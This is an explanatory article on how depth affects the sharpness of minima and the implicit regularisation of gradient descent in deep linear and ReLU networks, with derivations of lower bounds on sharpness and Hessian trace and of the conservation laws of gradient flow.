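# How depth affects the flatness and implicit regularisation of solutions in deep linear and ReLU networks

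## What is a deep linear network, and what do "flat" and "implicit regularisation" mean?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, and most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The step size η controls how far they move each time.

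Large networks usually have more weights than the training examples can determine, so many settings of the weights reach the same lowest loss. Researchers call a setting sharp if the loss curves steeply around it and flat if the loss curves gently. Different settings may also compute functions that agree on the training examples but differ elsewhere, so one network may generalise (predict well on new examples) while another does not. Depth, the number of layers, influences both the curvature and the function. People easily confuse these two effects because a popular conjecture holds that flat solutions are the ones that generalise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces this conjecture back to 1997.

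A deep linear network is what remains of a network without its nonlinear functions. It computes

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ... W_1 x,

where W_1 to W_L are the weight matrices and L is the depth. (Some papers count layers of neurons instead, and so call a network with two weight matrices a three-layer network.) A product of matrices is just another matrix, so the predictions depend only on W_L ... W_1, which Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, call the end-to-end matrix. If no layer in between is narrower than the smaller of the input and the output, the product can equal any matrix at all. Depth then adds no functions and removes none. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, accept the consequence, which is that such a network will do poorly on complex real problems. What depth does change is the shape of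 the loss and the route that training takes across it.

For n training examples (x_i, y_i), the loss is the squared error averaged over examples,

loss = (1/n) Σ ‖y_i − W_L ... W_1 x_i‖²,

with no factor of one half. Many papers, Cohen and Razin's notes among them, do put a half in front. That halves every gradient and every curvature, so their sharpness figures need doubling before a comparison.

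### Two weights in place of one

Suppose the inputs are single numbers with an average square of 1, and the correct rule is y = x. A network with one weight w has loss (1 − w)², a parabola with its minimum at w = 1. If the weight is split in two, the network computes y = w_2 w_1 x and its loss is (1 − w_2 w_1)². This loss is zero wherever w_2 = 1/w_1, so the single minimum becomes a hyperbola of minima, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on the hyperbola computes the same function, y = x.

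The loss surface is no longer bowl-shaped either. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, while the origin, halfway between them, has loss 1. The origin is a saddle point, meaning that the slope there is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proves that larger deep linear networks are similar, in that every local minimum is global and every other point of zero slope is a saddle.

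The route changes too. The cleanest way to see this is gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that each weight moves continuously at a speed equal to minus its own slope. A single weight obeys dw/dt = 2(1 − w): it moves fastest at the start and slows as it arrives. With two weights,

dw_1/dt = 2 w_2 (1 − w_2 w_1) and dw_2/dt = 2 w_1 (1 − w_2 w_1),

so each weight's speed is proportional to the size of the other. If both start equal and small, the product u = w_2 w_1 obeys du/dt = 4u(1 − u), which gives an S-shaped curve with a long wait and then a rapid rise. Saxe and colleagues derived this curve (with the half in the loss, hence half the speed). Starting from weights of 0.01, the product spends two thirds of its journey to 0.99 getting to one half. A single weight that starts at the same product covers half the distance in about 15 per cent of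 its time.

*On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) describes the general effect of extra layers as preconditioning, which rescales the gradient with respect to the end-to-end matrix by an amount that depends on the matrix's current value. This can change how fast the loss falls, even in the long run. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) showed that more depth gives a steeper power-law decline in loss on tasks whose target lies largely along directions in which the inputs vary little, but doesn't change the exponent on easier tasks.

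### Curvature, sharpness and the step size

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most curved direction, and a flat minimum has low sharpness. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dinh and colleagues list other definitions, which use the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, or the worst loss within a small ball around the minimum.

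For the two-weight network, the Hessian at any minimum has the rows

(2w_2², 2) and (2, 2w_1²).

One eigenvalue is 0 because the loss does not change along the hyperbola. The other is 2(w_1² + w_2²). The sharpness is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), though both networks compute y = x. The Hessian trace equals the sharpness here because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. Networks with larger matrices usually have several nonzero eigenvalues, so one minimum can have the lower trace while another has the lower sharpness.

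The Hessian at the origin also differs between two weights and three. For the two-weight loss, its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and the loss decreases along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue. For (1 − w_3 w_2 w_1)², every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the Hessian can't be used to find a direction of descent. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* shows that saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue exist in deep linear networks with three or more weight matrices.

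Sharpness matters for training because it limits the step size. Consider a one-dimensional quadratic ½aw², whose second derivative is a and whose minimum is at 0. Its slope at w is aw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w,

and t steps multiply the starting value by (1 − ηa)^t. This shrinks towards zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, in other words if a is positive and below 2/η. Above 2/η each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian gives a separate one-dimensional problem of this sort, so the largest eigenvalue decides. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22, and the error in the steep direction shrinks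 by a factor of 0.8 per step while flipping sign. At η = 0.11 the threshold is about 18, and the same error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or nearly fortyfold in twenty steps.

Near a minimum, a network's loss is approximately quadratic, so gradient descent cannot settle stably at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle stably at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, ran gradient descent on a two-weight network from a point beside a sharp minimum. The weights left that minimum and moved along the valley until they reached a flat enough part.

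The quadratic approximation predicts less of what happens further from a minimum. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness tends to rise during training while it is below 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. Once sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate, as the approximation predicts, but training does not diverge. Sharpness then hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime they called the edge of stability.

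### The same function at any sharpness

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are an instance of a general symmetry. Multiplying one layer of a linear network by a positive number c and dividing another by c leaves the end-to-end matrix and every prediction unchanged, but it changes the curvature. Dinh and colleagues showed that the second derivatives with respect to the enlarged layer shrink by a factor of c², those with respect to the reduced layer grow by c², and the mixed derivatives between the two layers stay the same. In the example, adding 0.01 to the weight w_2 = 0.1 changes the product by 0.1, because the change is multiplied by w_1 = 10. A large enough c can make any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily sharp. Rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat, because sharpness has a lower bound that depends on depth.

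ReLU networks have the same symmetry, because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues concluded that most notions of flatness cannot explain generalisation directly, because a sharp network and a flat one can compute the same function. Their construction proves that some sharp solutions generalise. It does not show whether training ever reaches one, which depends on the initial weights.

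### What gradient flow conserves

In the two-weight example, gradient flow satisfies w_1 dw_1/dt = w_2 dw_2/dt, so w_2² − w_1² never changes. The weights follow the curve set by its initial value until they reach the hyperbola of minima. Weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) end at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 4, while weights that start at (2, 0) end near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is about 8.9.

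The same thing happens with matrices. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix. By the chain rule, the flow moves layer k according to

dW_k/dt = −(W_L ... W_{k+1})^T G (W_{k−1} ... W_1)^T,

where T marks a transpose and an empty product counts as the identity. Multiply this on the right by W_k^T. Then write the same equation for layer k+1 and multiply it on the left by W_{k+1}^T. Both give −(W_L ... W_{k+1})^T G (W_k ... W_1)^T, so

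W_{k+1}^T (dW_{k+1}/dt) = (dW_k/dt) W_k^T.

Adding to each side its own transpose turns the left side into the time derivative of W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} and the right side into that of W_k W_k^T. The difference

W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} − W_k W_k^T

therefore keeps its starting value for the whole of training. Nothing in the argument used squared error; any differentiable loss on the end-to-end matrix will do.

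When this difference is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers, the network is balanced, which constrains the layers' singular values. Any matrix M factors as U S V^T, where U and V only rotate or reflect and S is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. M stretches its input by these factors along perpendicular directions, the singular vectors, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a balanced network, all layers share the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer line up with the input directions of the next. The rotations between layers therefore cancel, and the end-to-end matrix of L layers is U S^L V^T, where S now holds the shared singular values. For example, if a four-layer balanced network stretches a singular direction by 16, each layer stretches it by 2.

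Exact balance is an idealisation, but small starting weights come close to it. If the entries start at a small size ε, the difference starts at order ε² and stays there while the weights grow. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that the matrix law holds for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them. With a ReLU between them, a weaker version holds: for each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant.

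The law does not hold exactly for finite steps. In the two-weight example, one step of gradient descent multiplies w_2² − w_1² by 1 − 4η²r², where η is the step size and r = 1 − w_2 w_1 is the remaining error. Small steps barely change this difference, but large steps can remove much of it.

### When all minima agree, and when they do not

Regularisation normally means adding a penalty to the loss, such as one on large weights, to steer training towards some solutions. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions without any penalty. Researchers use the term both for a tendency towards certain weights among those that compute the same function and for a tendency towards certain functions. Which sense applies depends on the data.

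In the overdetermined case, the training inputs span every direction of the input space, which requires at least as many examples as input dimensions. Squared error, as a function of the end-to-end matrix, then has a single lowest point, at the average of y x^T times the inverse of the average of x x^T. All global minima therefore compute the same function and have the same test error, so sharpness can affect only whether and how training reaches one of them. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, work in this setting and state that they study optimisation, not generalisation.

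In the underdetermined case, many end-to-end matrices fit the data equally well. Take one training example with input (1, 1) and target 2. The coefficients (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit it exactly, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 2 and 0. A setting of the weights that fits the data exactly is called an interpolating solution. Which one the network learns, and so how well it generalises, depends on the training method. Cohen and Razin's main example is filling in the missing entries of a table, with the aim of finding a completion of low rank. Rank is hard to minimise, so a common substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Depth biases gradient descent towards low rank, though not simply by minimising the nuclear norm. Cohen and Razin note that, under mild conditions, the path of the end-to-end matrix in a balanced network is not gradient flow on any loss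 function, so the bias is not a hidden penalty in the ordinary sense.

In underdetermined ordinary regression, flatness alone cannot pick out the right function, as Mulayoff and Michaeli point out. In the example above, adding a multiple of (1, −1) to each row of the first layer alters the coefficients but changes no prediction on the training input, whatever the other weights are. The loss around the new weights is therefore identical to the loss around the old ones, with the same Hessian, so both solutions are equally flat. When the training data are scattered entries of a table, this symmetry need not exist, and flatness may carry information about the function.

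### What the linear model keeps and leaves out

Deep linear networks are not used in practice, but researchers study them because their training equations are often solvable and because extra layers don't change the set of functions the network can represent. Any effect of depth must therefore come through training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends them for this reason as a model of how depth affects learning. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare their role to that of the harmonic oscillator in physics.

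Some evidence suggests that deep linear networks resemble real networks in behaviour as well as in form. Saxe and colleagues compared their S-shaped curves with those of a network that had a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer and found a reasonable match, though they expected this to vary with the problem. Watanabe and colleagues saw a similar dependence on depth in ReLU networks. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go furthest. They urge theorists to explain a phenomenon as far as they can with linear networks before invoking nonlinearity, but grant that some phenomena may require it.

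Deep linear networks are less expressive than nonlinear ones, and some results about them weaken or fail when a nonlinearity is added. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) shows that the guarantee that every local minimum is global fails even when the activation functions are only slightly nonlinear. The full conservation law reduces to a statement about norms. Extending the theory to deep nonlinear networks also remains hard. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves a linear model exactly and extends part of the theory to nonlinear networks, but still lists deep nonlinear networks among its main limitations.

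## Do minima get sharper as layers are added?

Minima that compute the same function can differ widely in sharpness, so a claim that depth makes minima sharper has to be about the lowest sharpness any minimum can have. When each layer is a single weight, this lowest sharpness has an exact formula. It rises with depth if the network has to multiply its input by a large number, but if the number is small, the first few extra layers lower it.

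### One weight per layer

Let the inputs and outputs be single numbers, and write p = w_L ... w_1 for the product of the weights. Let s² be the average of x², and let τ be the average of xy divided by s², which is the ordinary least-squares slope. Completing the square gives

loss = s²(p − τ)² + constant,

so the minima are all the settings with p = τ (assume that τ is not zero). The second derivative with respect to w_j and w_k has two parts. One contains the factor p − τ, which vanishes at a minimum. The other is 2s² (∂p/∂w_j)(∂p/∂w_k). Since ∂p/∂w_j is the product of all the other weights, it equals τ/w_j at a minimum, and the Hessian has the entries

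2s²τ² / (w_j w_k).

This matrix is 2s²τ² z z^T, where z is the column (1/w_1, ..., 1/w_L). It multiplies z by a number and sends every direction perpendicular to z to zero. It therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue:

sharpness = 2s²τ² (1/w_1² + ... + 1/w_L²).

The average of some positive numbers is never below their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are. The geometric mean of the terms 1/w_j² is |τ|^(−2/L) at every minimum, because the product of the weights is always τ. The sum is therefore at least L|τ|^(−2/L), and

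lowest sharpness = 2L s² |τ|^(2−2/L),

which the network reaches when every weight has the same size, |τ|^(1/L). Mulayoff and Michaeli, who derive both formulas, point out that flattest minima are rare. The minima form 2^(L−1) separate valleys, one for each pattern of signs whose product has the sign of τ, and each valley contains exactly one flattest point.

With s² = 1, the lowest sharpness is:

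| Target τ | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 64 | about 243 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

These are lower bounds on sharpness, not typical values. A two-layer network with weights 11 and 4/11 also computes y = 4x, but its sharpness is about 242, nearly the same as that of the flattest ten-layer network.

### Why small targets behave differently

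The sharpness at a flattest minimum is 2s² times a sum of L equal terms, one per layer. Each term is the square of ∂p/∂w_j, the sensitivity of the product to one weight. This sensitivity has size |τ|^(1−1/L), which is 1 with one layer for any target τ, the square root of |τ| with two, and approaches |τ| as more layers are added. For a target of 4, adding layers increases both the number of terms and the size of each. For a target of 0.1, it increases the number of terms but shrinks each one, from 1 with one layer to 0.1 with two and towards 0.01 with many.

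Setting the derivative of ln(2L) + (2 − 2/L) ln|τ| with respect to L to zero shows where these effects balance. The lowest sharpness falls until about

L = 2 ln(1/|τ|)

and rises afterwards. For τ = 0.1 the turning point is 4.6, and five layers give the lowest value, 0.251. The subsequent rise is slow, and the network needs 96 layers before its flattest minimum is sharper than the minimum of a single layer. For targets above about 0.6 the turning point lies below one layer, so there is no initial fall. In whole layers, going from one to two lowers the floor only if |τ| is below one half.

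Mulayoff and Michaeli introduce their results by saying that "all minima become sharper as the network gets deeper". The floor on sharpness does rise with depth for large targets, but for small ones it rises only beyond the turning point. The size of the target depends on the units. Expressing the labels in centimetres instead of metres multiplies τ by 100, which can move a task from one regime to the other.

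Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, reach a similar conclusion for networks with many inputs but only one neuron in each layer. They define a dataset's difficulty, Q, as the squared length of the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data. Q takes the place of τ², and the effect of depth at a balanced minimum depends on whether Q is above or below 1. They calculated Q for two-class subsets of two image datasets and one spoken-word dataset, and found that it grew with the number of examples. Larger datasets should therefore tend towards the regime in which adding layers makes minima sharper.

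### Full matrices

The scalar formula carries over almost unchanged to layers that are matrices, provided that the data are white. This means that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, so that the average of x x^T is the identity. Let M be the best end-to-end matrix and σ its largest singular value, with singular vectors u and v such that Mv = σu. If no hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of the input and the output, Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that

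lowest sharpness = 2L σ^(2−2/L).

The lowest sharpness a minimum can have depends on M only through its largest singular value, so it is the same for a target with singular values 4, 4 and 4 as for one with 4, 0 and 0.

Their proof is a minimax argument, but a shorter version gives the same bound. For each layer k, let A_k be the product of the layers after it and B_k the product of the layers before it (either is the identity if there are none). Small changes Δ_k to the layers change the end-to-end matrix by the sum of A_k Δ_k B_k. On white data, the loss then rises by the squared size of that change, so the curvature is twice the squared size per unit of squared change in the weights. Write a_k = A_k^T u and b_k = B_k v, and choose Δ_k = a_k b_k^T. The curvature in this direction is at least

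2 (|a_1|²|b_1|² + ... + |a_L|²|b_L|²),

and the sharpness can't be lower than the curvature in any one direction. As in the scalar case, the sum is at least L times the geometric mean of its terms.

We can bound that mean by pairing a_k with b_{k+1} for each k from 1 to L − 1. Since A_k B_{k+1} is the whole product M, the dot product of a_k and b_{k+1} is u^T M v = σ, so |a_k||b_{k+1}| ≥ σ. The two remaining vectors, b_1 = v and a_L = u, have length 1. The product of all the lengths is therefore at least σ^(L−1), which makes the sharpness at least 2L σ^(2−2/L). A balanced network attains this bound.

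Depth also adds flat directions. The Hessian at a minimum has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as M has entries. If all L layers are square matrices of the same size, at least a fraction 1 − 1/L of the directions in weight space therefore have no curvature at any minimum, however sharp. With ten layers, that is at least 90 per cent of directions.

### What the flattest minima look like

A network can reach the bound only if every inequality in the argument is an equality. The terms |a_k||b_k| must then all be equal, so each layer amplifies the signal v by the same factor, σ^(1/L), and the gain after k layers is σ^(k/L). The vectors a_k and b_{k+1} must also be parallel, so the direction in which v leaves one layer is a singular vector of both that layer and the next. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe this as a coupling between layers that forms a separate path through the network for the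 most amplified signal.

Other signals are less constrained. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that a flattest network amplifies no signal by more than √L σ^(k/L) over the first k layers. They illustrate this with eight six-layer networks that all compute the same four-by-four matrix, four at arbitrary minima and four at flattest ones. Some of the arbitrary networks amplified signals strongly in the middle layers and then reduced them. In the flattest networks, the largest gain at each layer was never much above the gain of v. They also show that a largest singular value of σ^(1/L) in every layer is sufficient for a minimum to be flattest.

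Balanced minima are among the flattest, but they are not always the only ones. With one weight per layer, the flattest minima are all balanced, since their weights all have the same size. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) shows that in deep matrix factorization, some unbalanced minima are just as flat as the balanced ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) treats the balanced minima as the only flattest ones, but the sharpness it calculates for them agrees with the floor above once the factor of one half in its loss is removed.

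Kamber and Parhi do so with an exact formula for the sharpness at any minimum, which Mulayoff and Michaeli had considered intractable. For two layers on white data it is simply

sharpness = 2 (σ_max(W_1)² + σ_max(W_2)²),

where σ_max is the largest singular value of a layer. The smaller singular values don't appear in it at all. Suppose that M is diagonal with entries 11, 2 and 1. The balanced solution splits the 2 into √2 times √2. Kamber and Parhi split it into 3 in the first layer and 2/3 in the second, and leave the other entries balanced. Both networks have a sharpness of 44, the lowest possible.

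With three layers, even the largest singular value of a layer can vary between flattest minima. For M with diagonal entries 1 and 0.1, Kamber and Parhi give a flattest minimum whose first layer has entries 1 and 1.1. The largest singular value of that layer exceeds σ^(1/L) = 1, so Mulayoff and Michaeli's sufficient condition is not necessary. We can therefore infer little from low sharpness about how a network handles the weaker directions of its target.

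### Inputs that are not white

Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Marion and Chizat bound the lowest sharpness for any input data when the network has one output. Let w* be the shortest coefficient vector that minimises the loss, Λ the largest eigenvalue of the average of x x^T, and a the mean square of the inputs along the direction of w*. Then

2La |w*|^(2−2/L) ≤ lowest sharpness ≤ 2|w*|^(2−2/L) √((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²).

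For white data, a and Λ are both 1, and the expression under the root is (2L−1) + (L−1)² = L², so both bounds equal 2L|w*|^(2−2/L). This matches Mulayoff and Michaeli's formula because the only nonzero singular value of a one-row matrix is its length. For any data, the ratio of the bounds approaches 1 as L grows, but this can take many layers. If |w*| = 1, a = 1 and Λ = 10, the bounds are 4 and about 35 for two layers, 20 and 89 for ten, and 2,000 and 2,189 for a thousand.

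Between those bounds, depth can again lower the floor, even for a target of size 1. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have mean squares 1 and 10, and the target equals the first input. A single layer has a sharpness of 20 because the second input varies so much, even though the target does not depend on it. With two layers, first-layer weights of √3 and 0 and a second-layer weight of 1/√3 reduce the sharpness to about 6.7, because the small second-layer weight makes the network less sensitive to the first-layer weight on the second input. At ten layers the floor is back at 20, and from then on it is 2L. Adding layers therefore reliably raises the floor only at large depth, while at small depth the effect depends on the size of the target and how the inputs vary.

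### Why there is a floor but no ceiling

Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling the layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. In the scalar formula, this happens when one weight shrinks towards zero and its term 1/w_j² grows without bound. The sum cannot approach zero, because every weight would then have to be large and their product would exceed τ. Sharpness varies continuously along each valley, so a network with at least two layers has minima of every sharpness above the floor.

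For matrices with one output, Marion and Chizat show that the sharpness of any minimum is at least

2a |w*|^(2−1/L) (1/‖W_1‖ + ... + 1/‖W_L‖),

where ‖W_k‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rescaling drives one of these terms up without limit. This bound alone does not give a floor, because it becomes small when every layer has a large norm. Matrices, unlike single weights, can all be large while their product stays small, if they amplify signals that the next layer discards. The floor comes from the separate lower bound above, which doesn't involve the norms.

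Without a penalty on the weights, the sharpness of the minima has no upper limit. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With one weight per layer, all global minima of the penalised loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues, except at two critical values of the target, where a product of zero gives an equally low loss. For example, adding 0.1(w_1² + w_2²) to the loss (1 − w_2 w_1)² leaves only two minima, with both weights equal to √0.9 or both equal to −√0.9. For matrices, they prove that each layer has the same Frobenius norm at every global minimum for almost every target. They also derive a lower bound on the Hessian trace, but whether any minimum reaches it remains open.

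### The Hessian trace gives some different answers

Many papers define flatness by the Hessian trace instead of the sharpness. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, whose main subject is how noise in the labels affects the minimum that training selects, calculate the lowest possible trace. They assume a linear teacher, which means that the labels are Mx plus noise that averages to zero. Write C for the average of x x^T over the full dataset, C^(1/2) for the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is C, tr C for the sum of its diagonal entries, and d_y for the number of outputs. After doubling, to remove the half in their loss,

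lowest Hessian trace = 2L N^(2−2/L) (d_y tr C)^(1/L),

where N is the nuclear norm of M C^(1/2). The network must be wide enough to represent M.

The proof pairs A_k with B_{k+1} as before. At a minimum, the trace is twice the sum of the terms ‖A_k‖² ‖B_k C^(1/2)‖², and the product of two matrices' Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm of their product. Each pair therefore contributes at least N, which takes the place of σ in the sharpness argument. The leftover factors at the two ends give d_y and tr C.

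For white data with d inputs and d outputs, the formula simplifies to 2L d² m^(2−2/L), where m is the mean of the singular values of M, zeros included. Apart from the factor d², this is the scalar formula with m in place of τ. The lowest trace thus has its own turning point, which depends on the mean singular value rather than the largest. Take ten inputs and ten outputs, and a matrix M with one singular value of 4 and nine of zero, so that m = 0.4:

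| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness | 2 | 16 | 64 | about 243 |
| Lowest Hessian trace | 200 | 160 | about 202 | about 384 |

Going from one layer to two raises the lowest sharpness among the minima eightfold and lowers the lowest trace by a fifth. With one layer, all 100 Hessian eigenvalues are 2, because every weight affects the loss equally whatever the target is. With two layers, the network can have almost no curvature in directions that don't contribute to the target, but it then has more curvature in the direction that does.

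The smallest possible sharpness and trace are both positive and grow in proportion to L once the network is deep enough, and neither measure has an upper bound. The smallest sharpness on white data depends on the target's largest singular value, while the smallest trace depends on the target's nuclear norm, which can favour low-rank functions when the data leave M undetermined.

Which weights are flattest also depends on the measure. For two layers and white data with as many outputs as inputs, minimising the trace requires a balanced network, but minimising the sharpness does not. With three or more layers, the first and last layers of Xu and colleagues' solution carry the differences between the singular values of M, while the middle layers amplify every direction that M uses by the same factor, m^(1/L). A network of lowest sharpness must amplify its strongest signal by σ^(1/L) in every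 layer, and no network can meet both conditions unless all the singular values of M are equal.

The differences can be small. For three layers and a target with diagonal entries 4 and 1, the balanced network has a sharpness of 38.1 and a trace of 83.6, while the network with the lowest trace has a sharpness of 39.1 and a trace of 81.4. Even so, Kamber and Parhi caution that conclusions drawn from one measure may not hold under another.

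Plots can mislead more seriously when researchers compare the flatness of two minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them, as they often do. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that in a two-weight network, the curvature along this line is always the same at both ends. For example, the curvature along the line between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is about 1.6 at each end, although the second minimum is about fifty times as sharp.

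## Does gradient descent with small steps reach the flattest minima?

While the sharpness is well below 2/η, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow, whose endpoint depends on the starting weights and the inputs. From a balanced start on white data, any global minimum that gradient flow reaches has the lowest sharpness of any global minimum. From small random weights, gradient flow ends at a solution whose sharpness is within a constant factor of the lowest. This factor depends on the data, not on width or depth, and can be large for inputs as uneven as photographs.

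### Balanced and unbalanced starts

In the two-weight network with loss (1 − w_2 w_1)², gradient flow conserves the difference D = w_2² − w_1². At a minimum the product of the weights is 1, so (w_1² + w_2²)² = D² + 4. The sharpness there is 2(w_1² + w_2²), which gives

final sharpness = 2√(D² + 4).

A balanced start has D = 0 and leads to a sharpness of 4, the lowest possible. A start at (10, 0) leads to a sharpness of about 200, however small the steps. The final sharpness depends on D, the difference between the squared weights, and not on their ratio. In a start at (0.3, 0.01), one weight is thirty times the other, but both are so small that D is close to 0 and the final sharpness is 4.004.

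Mulayoff and Michaeli apply the same conservation law to matrices. They assume white data and square layers that all start as the identity matrix. Such a network is exactly balanced and stays so under gradient flow. If it reaches a global minimum, each layer's singular values must be the L-th roots of the singular values of the target matrix M, so no other global minimum is flatter.

The "if" is needed. Take two layers of one weight each, both starting at 1, and a target of −1. The weights remain equal, so their product cannot become negative, and the flow ends at the saddle at the origin. Mulayoff and Michaeli rule this out for gradient descent by requiring M to be positive definite (symmetric with positive eigenvalues). Gradient descent then converges to a flattest minimum if

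η ≤ (1/(2L)) min(1, σ^(−(2−2/L))),

where σ is the largest singular value of M. When σ is at least 1, this is half the largest step size at which that minimum is stable.

### Small random starting weights

Exact balance is a special case. Marion and Chizat prove a result for small random weights, for overdetermined regression with one output and inputs that need not be white. Let Λ and λ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the average of x x^T. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient flow converges to a minimum with

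sharpness ≤ 4 (Λ/λ) × lowest sharpness.

The ratio Λ/λ, called the condition number, measures how unevenly the inputs vary. Neither width nor depth appears in the factor.

The proof starts from the conservation law, which implies that if all layers start small, W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} and W_k W_k^T remain almost equal even after the layers have grown. The last layer is a single row because there is one output, so W_L^T W_L has rank one. W_{L−1} W_{L−1}^T is nearly the same matrix, so W_{L−1} must also be close to rank one. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer, down to W_1.

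Marion and Chizat make this precise with a number ε, which adds three times the largest squared Frobenius norm of any starting layer to twice the sum of the starting imbalances. Write σ_k for the largest singular value of layer k. Throughout training:

- the squares of a layer's other singular values add up to at most ε;
- σ_k² differs by at most ε between any two layers;
- the squared cosine of the angle between the main output direction of layer k and the main input direction of layer k+1 is at least 1 − ε/σ_{k+1}².

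Once the weights have grown, each layer transmits essentially one signal, amplifies it by the same factor as every other layer, and outputs it in the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

Gradient flow must also avoid stalling at the saddle at the origin. Marion and Chizat assume that the starting loss is no higher than that of an all-zero network and that the starting gradient is not zero. Setting one layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies both conditions. Gradient flow soon brings the loss strictly below that of the all-zero network and never raises it again, so the end-to-end vector cannot return to zero.

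This keeps the slope from vanishing too early. The size of the slope with respect to W_1 is the length of W_L ... W_2 times the length of the gradient with respect to the end-to-end vector. If W_1 is large, all the layers are large and aligned, so W_L ... W_2 is large. If W_1 is small, W_L ... W_2 must be large enough to keep the end-to-end vector away from zero. In both cases the squared slope is at least a constant μ times the excess loss, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared slope, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

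At the end of training, the aligned layers together produce the best coefficient vector w*, and each contributes nearly the same gain. The proof shows that every layer's gain σ_k lies between (|w*|/2)^(1/L) and (2|w*|)^(1/L). The upper limit on the gains restricts how much a change in one layer can affect the output, so the sharpness is at most 8LΛ|w*|^(2−2/L). The flattest minimum has sharpness at least 2Lλ|w*|^(2−2/L), so the solution that training reaches is at most 4Λ/λ times as sharp.

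The proof holds only for very small starting weights. It assumes |w*| ≥ 1 and 32L√ε ≤ 1, so each layer of a ten-layer network must start with a Frobenius norm of at most about 0.002. Marion and Chizat also trained ten-layer networks with five inputs on 50 examples. When the starting weights were small, the final sharpness lay between the theoretical bounds and did not depend on the step size. The final sharpness was higher when the starting weights were larger.

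None of this affects test error, because in the overdetermined case all global minima compute the same function.

### When the gap is real

The 4 in the theorem comes from a loose bound in the proof. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the final network approaches exact balance, and an exactly balanced solution is a flattest minimum when the data is white.

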